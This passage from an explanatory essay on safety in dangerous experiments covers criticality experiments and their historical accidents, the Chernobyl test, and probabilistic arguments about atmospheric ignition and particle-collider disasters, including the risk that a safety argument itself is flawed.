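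Stamatelatos and colleagues give two arguments for analysing failure. First, people usually agree more easily on what counts as a failure than on what counts as a success. An aircraft that crashes has clearly failed, while one that flies lower than planned may or may not have succeeded. Second, the number of failures worth modelling is manageable. Engineers who studied the Minuteman nuclear missile found that three fault trees, for two kinds of unintended launch and an accidental ignition of the motor, gave a complete overview of the system.

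Leveson and Thomas object that a probability of "software failure" has little meaning, because software and people don't fail at random the way a pump roughly does. The English reactor's program wouldn't fail at random, since it would respond the same way every time the same circumstances arose. But an engineer who knows about the instruction can estimate how often those circumstances arise.

Suppose the invented vessel's computer has the same instruction, and that freezing the controls is dangerous only during the first five minutes of the two-hour feed. If a low-oil signal arrives at a random moment in 1 run in 100, it falls in the dangerous period in 0.01 × 5/120 of runs, or about 4 in 10,000. The same alarm sounds for low oil and for high temperature, so the operator might check the gearbox while the mixture overheats. If that happens half the time, the vessel bursts in about 2 runs in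 10,000. Independent faults in the cooling and the quench burst it just as often, but in this case no pump, valve or wire has to break.

When the computer detects a fault, it should stop the feed before opening the cooling valve fully, because the HAZOP found that too much cooling lets B accumulate.

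## How is each step of a dangerous experiment checked against the model?

One rule for the invented vessel was to stop the feed whenever the mixture fell below 75 °C. This checks a step against the hazard model only indirectly, because a thermometer doesn't show how much of ingredient B has accumulated. Physicists who experiment with uranium and plutonium have a better check. Before adding fuel, they can measure how close the material already is to a dangerous chain reaction and predict how much closer the next step will bring it. They have still had dozens of accidents, some because somebody skipped the check.

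### The approach to criticality

When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium atom, the atom releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons. These may split other atoms, but some escape or are absorbed by other materials first. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. Physicists call the material critical when k = 1.

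In a critical experiment, physicists bring fuel up to this point, often to find out how much fuel it takes. The danger is overshooting. Less than 1% of the neutrons arrive late, some of them many seconds after the atom splits. Just above k = 1, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, so it usually grows slowly enough for people to respond. At a slightly higher k, the material is prompt critical. The chain reaction can then sustain itself without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times in a fraction of a second. In one shallow tank of uranium solution, an estimated 1 mm of depth separated critical from prompt critical, according to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a history by American and Russian specialists.

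Physicists can anticipate the critical point by putting a steady source of neutrons in the fuel. Suppose the source supplies S neutrons per generation. Each batch produces kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. While k is below 1, the total settles at S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k). The fuel therefore multiplies the source by M = 1/(1 − k), called the subcritical multiplication. M is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

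M grows without limit as k approaches 1, so it is awkward to plot. Its inverse is easier because 1/M = 1 − k, which falls to zero when the fuel becomes critical. People rarely know the strength of the source, so *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook, estimates 1/M by dividing the initial count rate by the current one. According to *1/M Plot*, operators of pressurised water reactors also monitor this ratio while loading fuel, so that they notice an unexpected approach to criticality.

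Suppose 1/M is 0.20 with 8 units of fuel and 0.15 with 9. If each further unit also lowers it by 0.05, it will reach zero at 12 units, where the fuel should become critical. If the laboratory limits each step to half the remaining distance to 12 units, the next step can be at most 1.5 units, for a total of 10.5, where the straight line predicts that 1/M will be 0.075.

If the measurement agrees with the prediction, 1.5 units remain and the next step can be at most 0.75. If 1/M is 0.05 instead, a line through the last two points reaches zero at 11.25 units, and the limit on the next step falls to 0.375. The rule keeps the fuel below critical as long as the real distance to criticality is more than half the predicted distance. The experimenter can correct the estimate after each step.

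### When the straight line misleads

The prediction can be off by more than that, especially early on. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* gives an example in which operators gradually withdraw a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, from a reactor. The last column here extends a line through each reading and the one before it:

| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical point (inches) |
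|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 |

The first two readings suggest that the reactor will become critical at 22 inches, but it actually does so at about 13. At 2 inches, the half-distance rule would let the operators move the rod another 10 inches, leaving them only about an inch short of criticality. The first few inches of a rod's travel often have little effect because there are fewer neutrons near the edge of the fuel. An experimenter should therefore take small steps at first, whatever the line predicts.

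The curve can bend either way as fuel is added. *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a Los Alamos conference paper, explains that a curve that flattens out as it falls is on the safe side, because extending it in a straight line underestimates the critical mass. A curve that steepens as it falls can lead people to overestimate it. One reason this happens is that neutrons from different parts of the assembly don't contribute equally to the multiplication, so equal units of fuel can have unequal effects.

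The measurement can also be wrong. In October 1958, researchers at Vinca in Yugoslavia were raising the level of heavy water around uranium rods in steps, trying to get close to criticality without reaching it. After the last step, two detectors levelled off, as they should below the critical point. A third behaved erratically, and the researchers disconnected it. But the two detectors had levelled off because they had reached their maximum reading, and the power was still rising. After several minutes somebody smelled ozone and realised what had happened. One of the six people present died, and the others had severe radiation sickness. A steady reading can mean either that the power is stable or that the detector has reached its limit, so the disagreement with the third detector was a reason to stop.

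### Working by hand at Los Alamos

Early experimenters at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, did much of this work by hand because the war made it urgent. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was alone at the assembly, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2 kg ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the metal, which raised k. As he moved the last 4.4 kg brick over the top, the neutron counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He began to withdraw his hand, but the brick slipped and fell onto the assembly, which became prompt critical. He quickly pushed the brick away, but he had received about 510 rem of radiation (a few hundred rem can kill) and died 28 days later. A guard in the building received about 50 rem.

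Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing several people how to bring the same plutonium ball to criticality, this time with two hollow beryllium hemispheres as the reflector. He held the upper hemisphere with his thumb in a hole at the top and lowered it slowly, with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The upper hemisphere slipped into place. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

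Both men knew the physics well. *Criticality and Radiation Accidents* places them on the team that assembled the plutonium core for Trinity, the first nuclear test. Daghlian had made the right check and decided to stop, but he was holding the brick above the assembly, so when he lost his grip it fell where he had decided not to put it. If the last piece had been raised from below, dropping it would have made the assembly safer. Slotin was giving a demonstration, so the danger was as great as in an experiment but there was less to learn.

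After the second death, Los Alamos moved its operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away, and Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, used shielded cells. Accidents continued, and some were much larger. The figures from McLaughlin and colleagues show how little the size of the burst mattered compared with where people were standing:

| Accident | Energy released (Slotin's accident = 1) | Where people were | Harm to people |
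|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | 3 | Holding a brick over the assembly | One death |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | 1 | In the same room | One death |
| Los Alamos, 1957 | 40 | A quarter of a mile away | No significant doses |
| Livermore, 1963 | 125 | Outside a heavily shielded vault | No dose above 0.12 rem |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | 20 | Within 2 metres | Two deaths |

At Livermore about 15 kg of uranium burned and another 10 kg melted across the floor. The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), the American standard for this work, allows a higher chance of an accident in such experiments than would be acceptable in a power reactor. The reasons it gives are that the assemblies contain few of the radioactive products that build up in a power reactor, and that shielding and simple operating rules can protect the staff. Distance is especially useful because it protects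 them even when the prediction is wrong.

### Hold points and stop rules

A hold point is a place in a procedure where work stops until somebody has checked a stated condition. An approach to criticality has one after every step. The experimenters wait for the count rate to settle, plot 1/M, and continue only if the new line shows room for the next step.

In April 1952, a Los Alamos team was building a cylinder from uranium plates by remote control. Two people independently made an error in the calculation, and the team went ahead with 11 plates. The regulations required a graph of the readings, but nobody had drawn one. McLaughlin and colleagues say it would have clearly shown that 11 was too many. The assembly went past critical, but the operators were far away and nobody was hurt. Having a second person repeat the calculation was a weaker check than the graph, which would have compared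 the plan with the measurements.

A machine can enforce a hold point. At Chalk River in Canada, around 1950, a technician was pumping heavy water into a small reactor. To keep him at the controls, a timer stopped the pump unless he pressed a button about every 10 seconds. When a physicist asked him to bring a tool to the top of the reactor, he wedged the button down with a chip of wood. He got involved in the work there while the water kept rising. The reactor became critical and its automatic shutdown worked, but three men received more than the quarterly radiation limit.

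A stop rule states in advance what result will end or interrupt the work. The automatic shutdown at Chalk River followed such a rule, acting when the power reached about 3 watts. The current American standard requires at least two safety devices that act automatically at a preset radiation level, and at least two detectors that can each trigger a shutdown. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirms that each device must be able to shut the assembly down alone, by a margin at least as large as the gap between critical and prompt critical. The devices must also remove reactivity faster than any expected operation can add it. A loss of power to any of them must trigger a shutdown, unlike in the invented vessel, where a power failure disabled both the cooling and the quench.

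People should set these limits before they start because they judge less well once they are tired, late or close to a result. AI developers face similar decisions about whether to stop when a test goes wrong. People should also decide in advance what has to happen before work resumes. McLaughlin and colleagues describe an accident in which somebody returned to the site without approval or a proper understanding of the hazard, and the impulsive actions that followed led to a death.

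### Two unlikely changes

Factories that process nuclear fuel have no reason to approach criticality, so they can keep well away from it. Their engineers use the double contingency principle, under which a criticality accident should require at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions at the same time. This principle can't govern a critical experiment, where reaching criticality is often the aim, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear criticality safety in operations with fissionable materials outside reactors* (2014) excludes such experiments from its scope.

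Two safeguards can be broken at the same time even if they fail in different shifts, because the first failure may still be undetected when the second occurs. Suppose two filters keep uranium out of a vessel, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift. If the crew checks and repairs both filters every shift, the chance that both fail in the same shift is one in a million. If nobody checks for 48 shifts, each has a 4.7% chance of having failed by the end, and the chance that both have is about 1 in 450.

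On 22 October 1965, a Soviet plant in Electrostal that turned uranium into oxide powder switched to uranium with about three times as much of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Because of the added danger, the staff had planned to install a third filter between the powder and a vacuum system, but they restarted production before it was in place. Twelve days later the criticality alarm sounded. Investigators found that the first filter was missing, the second was loose, and about 56 kg of uranium had collected in a vessel. Each of the four daily shifts was also supposed to have the vacuum system's water tested for uranium, but nobody had done so in those 12 days. Nobody was seriously hurt, but apparently none of the plant's three planned safeguards was working. Installing the third filter would have been a good hold point if the staff had made it a condition for restarting.

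### When the plan changes

A check applies only to the arrangement analysed, so a change of plan requires a new analysis. On 5 April 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, built an assembly from a hollow uranium ball and a heavy uranium reflector. They stayed into the evening to build a second one, identical except for a solid ball of polyethylene in the hollow. The senior specialist expected the plastic to have little effect, but it raised k considerably because its hydrogen slows neutrons, making them more likely to split atoms.

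The procedure also required them to move the lower half of the reflector well away from the uranium before lowering the upper half by hoist. They left it where it had been for the first assembly, 30 mm from closing. They had switched off the instrument that would have warned them, and nobody was in the control room, where a third specialist should have been. The assembly became prompt critical as they lowered the upper half, and both men died. They had theatre tickets for that evening, and the investigators blamed the accident on haste and overconfidence.

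The laboratory had a rule for this situation: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of what a change will do. The senior specialist had a good model of neutron behaviour, and used it to persuade himself that he could skip the measurement. Someone who is bound by a model stops when a check fails or hasn't been done, however confident they are. A good model may even make stopping harder, because experts can usually think of a reason why the next step will be fine.

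### The Chernobyl test

The test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was meant to improve safety. If the plant lost its outside power, the cooling pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators started. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could supply that power while slowing down. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they had tried this the year before, but the voltage fell too fast, so they had developed new voltage regulators to test.

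The plan was to run the test with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. On 25 April, the operators reduced the reactor to half power, but had to hold it there for hours because the grid needed its electricity. Soon after midnight, as they switched from one control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts for reasons nobody has established. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, was also building up in the fuel and making it hard to raise the power again. The operators pulled out many of the control rods to compensate, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* describes, but they only reached about 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test anyway.

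*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers known as INSAG-7, explains why this state was so dangerous. The cooling water in this type of reactor absorbed neutrons, so when more of it turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up and produce still more steam. Other effects normally outweighed this, but not with so many rods out. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and each had a length of graphite attached below it. As a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Designers had known about this flaw since 1983 but hadn't corrected it.

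A limit can work as a hold point only if the operators can check the current value before taking the next step. The requirement to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core could have stopped the test. The operators were below that by 1 a.m., but they thought the limit was only for keeping the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated the figure needed 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the controls, and the IAEA advisers think the operator probably didn't know the value during the critical part of the test.

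The test began at about 1:23 a.m. As the turbine slowed, four of the eight pumps slowed with it, and the water flow fell. Less than a minute later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that the descending rods probably contributed decisively.

The advisers' first report, in 1986, relied on Soviet accounts that put almost all the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges. For example, no rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although the advisers thought there should have been one. The chief engineer had also approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system, and the advisers believed that disconnecting it did not affect the accident. They still criticised the operators, who "did not stop and think" but changed the test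 on the spot.

*Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995), published in Nuclear Engineering International, also disputes the revised account. Anatoly Dyatlov had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, so he had a personal interest in the question. He points out that the alarms for excess power came about three seconds after somebody pressed the button, which fits the view that the shutdown system itself was at fault.

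The operators could have avoided the accident that night without knowing about the reactor's flaws, though those flaws probably contributed more to the explosion than the operators' mistakes did. They knew the power was less than a third of the planned minimum, and that the test procedure didn't cover this state. Some people told the advisers that running at 200 megawatts was acceptable because nothing in the normal procedures forbade it. That was a poor reason to begin an experiment, even if it reasonably answers a charge of breaking the rules. A rule to abandon the test whenever the power left the planned range would have protected the operators from dangers that were missing from their model.

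Such a rule also has to take effect while stopping is still safe. Once nearly all the control rods were out, pressing the shutdown button may have been what destroyed the reactor. The best time to stop was probably when the power had fallen to 30 megawatts, before the operators pulled out more rods to save the test.

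## What if the model of the hazard is wrong?

A rule to abandon the Chernobyl test could have worked because the operators saw the power fall while stopping was still safe. Some experiments would give no such warning. If a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, or a particle collider might destroy the Earth, people can't try it once and learn from the result. They have to rely on an argument that the disaster won't happen, so they need to know how likely that argument is to be wrong.

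### Igniting the atmosphere

While designing the first atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos worried that its heat might set off nuclear reactions in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy if they collide fast enough. If this heated the surrounding air until its nuclei reacted too, the burning could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists concluded from calculations that it couldn't, and they set off the bomb in July 1945 in the Trinity test.

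Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy. The main loss is radiation that electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei, which escapes because air is too transparent to absorb it. If S is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, the reactions can sustain themselves only at temperatures where S is below 1.

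Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions. In their worst case, nuclei reacted every time they met, and each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts. S still stayed above 1 at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. Heating enough air to the most dangerous temperatures would also have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the electrons would lose even more energy by colliding with light.

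Assuming the highest possible reaction rate is a good way to deal with an unknown number, because any error in the rate could only make the air safer than calculated. It gives less protection against a process that nobody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller accepted that a more complicated kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself. They called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that he thought the risk was greater at Trinity, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

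People often say that the physicists put the chance of disaster at three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces this figure to a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been higher, and that the estimate came out slightly lower. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton had thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

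Kent points out that LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he probably did say it. The figure therefore isn't evidence of the actual risk, though it may show how much risk Compton was willing to take.

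### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos designers badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model omitted the reactions of lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the fuel. Those reactions supplied most of the energy.

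The designers had allowed for some uncertainty, since the top of their range was twice the bottom. But a range like this usually reflects doubt about the numbers in a model, and widening it a little wouldn't have accounted for a missing reaction. The atmosphere calculation could also have left out a reaction, but it was better protected because it exaggerated the reactions it included and also covered other ingredients, such as the hydrogen in steam from the oceans.

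### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons. People worried about three possible disasters:

- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. A violent collision might create a bubble of a lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
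- **Strangelets.** These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.
- **Black holes.** A collision might make a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth from inside.

The main empirical reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, make the argument for the LHC in roughly these steps:

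1. *Match the energy.* A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary proton uses much of its energy just to carry the debris forward. To match a head-on collision of total energy E, it needs about E²/2m, where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. For the LHC's planned 14,000 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts) and a proton of 0.94 GeV, that is about 10⁸ GeV.
2. *Count the collisions.* About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second, which makes more than 3 × 10²² since the Earth formed. The LHC's two largest detectors each expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in total, so the Earth has already been through roughly 100,000 LHC programmes.
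3. *Look for damage.* The Earth is still here. So is the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area and has been through about a billion LHC programmes.
4. *Infer safety.* If such collisions were dangerous, some of these bodies should have been destroyed.

This argument works fairly directly for vacuum decay, since the bubble would spread at the speed of light however fast the colliding particles were moving. For black holes and strangelets, the argument has a gap between its last two steps. Whatever a cosmic ray makes keeps most of the ray's momentum, so it could pass right through the Earth. In a collider the two beams have nearly equal and opposite momentum, so a heavy product might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The Earth's survival might then show only that fast black holes are harmless.

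### Closing the gap with dense stars

Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this problem for black holes in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which would make it harmless. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, so Giddings and Mangano assumed that it doesn't happen and worked out what would follow.

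Most black holes from a collider would start with an electric charge. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down as it passed through matter, like any other charged particle. The Earth could stop those up to about half the largest mass the LHC might produce, and the Sun could stop heavier ones. Both have survived, which rules out any danger from charged black holes, even slow ones.

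A neutral black hole would be much harder to stop, because it would interact only through gravity and might hit about one particle while passing through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. The black hole would then start to consume the star.

The LHC could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger than usual at very short distances, as some theories with extra dimensions predict. How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends largely on the distance at which gravity returns to normal. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to threaten the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers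 know to be more than a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at any distance.

As worst-case assumptions, Giddings and Mangano had black holes grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. They also assumed that the cosmic rays were heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would. The result still depends on the collision energy, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to extend the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

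The history of these arguments is a reason for some caution. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek gave theoretical reasons why accelerators couldn't make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined them, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes. CERN's 2003 safety study then relied on black holes evaporating. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the physicist William Unruh's work weakened that argument before the 2008 studies appeared. Each time, the reasons changed but the conclusion didn't. This suggests that experts can easily make mistakes in such arguments, but also that a flawed argument for safety often has a true conclusion.

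### How much reassurance is enough?

Before RHIC started, two groups of physicists used astronomical evidence to put upper limits on the chance of a strangelet disaster. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz calculated a limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years from the rate at which stars explode. A Brookhaven panel used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays hit directly because it has no atmosphere. Its limits ranged from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10 billion, depending on the assumptions, and the panel said that even some of the weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error".

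Kent objected that these limits were not small for a disaster that would kill everyone. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and RHIC would surely not have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit allows a risk of up to 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to as many as one expected disaster over that time.

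The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If λ is the expected number of dangerous strangelets made by cosmic rays on the Moon, the Moon's chance of surviving is e^(−λ). On the panel's most cautious assumptions, λ was about 10,000 times the chance of a disaster at RHIC. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), effectively zero. If the chance of a disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, λ would be 1 and the Moon's chance of surviving would be 37%. Kent suspects that the panel overlooked the difference between these two cases.

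After Kent's criticism, the panel withdrew its reassuring comments and refined its calculations, which tightened the limits by a factor of ten. In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues say they rely mainly on physical theory, which gives several separate reasons to doubt that a collider could make a dangerous strangelet. They concede that the astronomical limits can fail under sufficiently odd assumptions, such as that strangelets decay in space before they reach a star but last long enough to do damage at RHIC. But they argue that such assumptions, even if true, wouldn't make RHIC any more likely to produce strangelets.

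Kent agrees that an upper limit isn't an estimate, and that the true risk may be zero. He objects that physicists decided for themselves what risk was acceptable, after the experiment was built. British rules for nuclear waste set a target of less than a 1 in a million chance per year of events that might kill about five people. By the same standard, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent acknowledges that the benefits of the research might justify more risk, but somebody would then have to make that case openly.

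### The survivors' view

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified another problem with arguments from survival: people can only make observations in places that haven't been destroyed, so they would find the Earth intact whether planet-destroying disasters were common or rare. By the same reasoning, the Earth's survival through years of RHIC and LHC operation is poor evidence that the colliders were safe.

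One solution is to look at bodies whose destruction wouldn't have killed the observers. The other planets are still there, and so are many very old stars. This works for black holes and strangelets unless the destruction of those bodies would also have destroyed the Earth. It doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed.

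Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed to put an upper limit on how often vacuum decay happens. Suppose such disasters happen at random, on average once every τ years in any given region. The chance that a region survives for a time t is then e^(−t/τ), so if τ is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to survive that long than to survive for 5 billion years. After allowing for the rate at which habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

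They then adopted the Brookhaven panel's assumption that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. That gives a risk from colliders of at most 10⁻¹² per year, or less than 0.01 expected deaths. This limit is much more reassuring than the earlier ones, but it is still above Kent's 10⁻¹⁵, and it depends on a model of how planets form and a particular way of reasoning about observers. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, shows for a related puzzle that the size of any observer selection effect depends heavily on the assumptions made.

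### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues proposed a general way to think about these mistakes. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the chance of X is the chance of X with A plus the chance of X without A:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the chance of X if A is true. The same applies to the other term, so:

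P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A). Suppose it gives a chance of 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 1 in a billion, but the second is 1 in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the reported figure. The table shows what happens with other numbers:

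| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

Mangano mentioned the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Once the reported chance is very small, making it smaller barely changes the total. Further work should check the argument or find out what would happen if it failed. For ordinary risks, like the 1 in 10 in the last row, the correction hardly matters.

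According to Ord and colleagues, a sound argument needs an adequate theory, a model that includes everything that matters, and correct calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an inadequate theory, because nobody then knew that radioactivity produces heat. The model for the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out reactions involving lithium-7, which made the explosion much larger than predicted. A calculation error caused the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

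They give some evidence that the chance of a flaw is, if anything, higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Medical papers may not be a good guide to physics, though, and many errors in a long calculation don't affect its conclusion.

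### Are the inputs just guesses?

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the LHC. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, which means a chance of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final assessment of the risk.

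The strongest reply is probably that a flaw in one argument leaves much other knowledge intact. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, gravity would still have to be unusually strong at short distances for the LHC to make any black holes. To be dangerous, the black holes would also have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. These conditions could well bring the figure below 0.15%, but somebody has to estimate their probabilities, which may depend on each other.

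*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with those of the *Challenger* launch, defends the use of rough probabilities because people who can't avoid a choice often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements. This seems right, since anyone who accepts the reported 1 in a billion is implicitly guessing that the second term is zero. But the guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so presenting "1 in a million" as a measurement would be misleading. The formula is more useful for showing that the reported figure can't be trusted by itself.

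A flaw could also mean the risk is lower than reported, but a chance of 1 in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the total risk is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, as the strongest forms of the precautionary principle would, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe how it might cause a disaster, even if they think every step unlikely.

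### Independent arguments

The best way to reduce the second term is usually to find another argument for the same conclusion. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in a billion as long as at least one is sound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is the same 1 in 1,000, the total risk drops from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion.

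Arguments can also share a weakness, just as the cooling and quench pumps shared a power supply. If both arguments rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, 50 times higher than if the arguments were independent. Kent made this point about RHIC. The astronomical limits used theoretical assumptions about strangelets, so an error in the theory might have undermined both the theoretical argument and the limits.

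For black holes, some of the dependence between assumptions helps. A black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably wrong about this process too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would show that they are harmless. The argument from white dwarfs covers the remaining case, in which black holes are both stable and neutral.

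People can also share a weakness. Johnson says that all five members of the 2008 safety group at CERN came from CERN's theory division, although the published report lists one at an institute in Moscow. One of the five was Mangano, whose paper with Giddings supplied much of the group's case on black holes. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate team argue that the experiment is dangerous.

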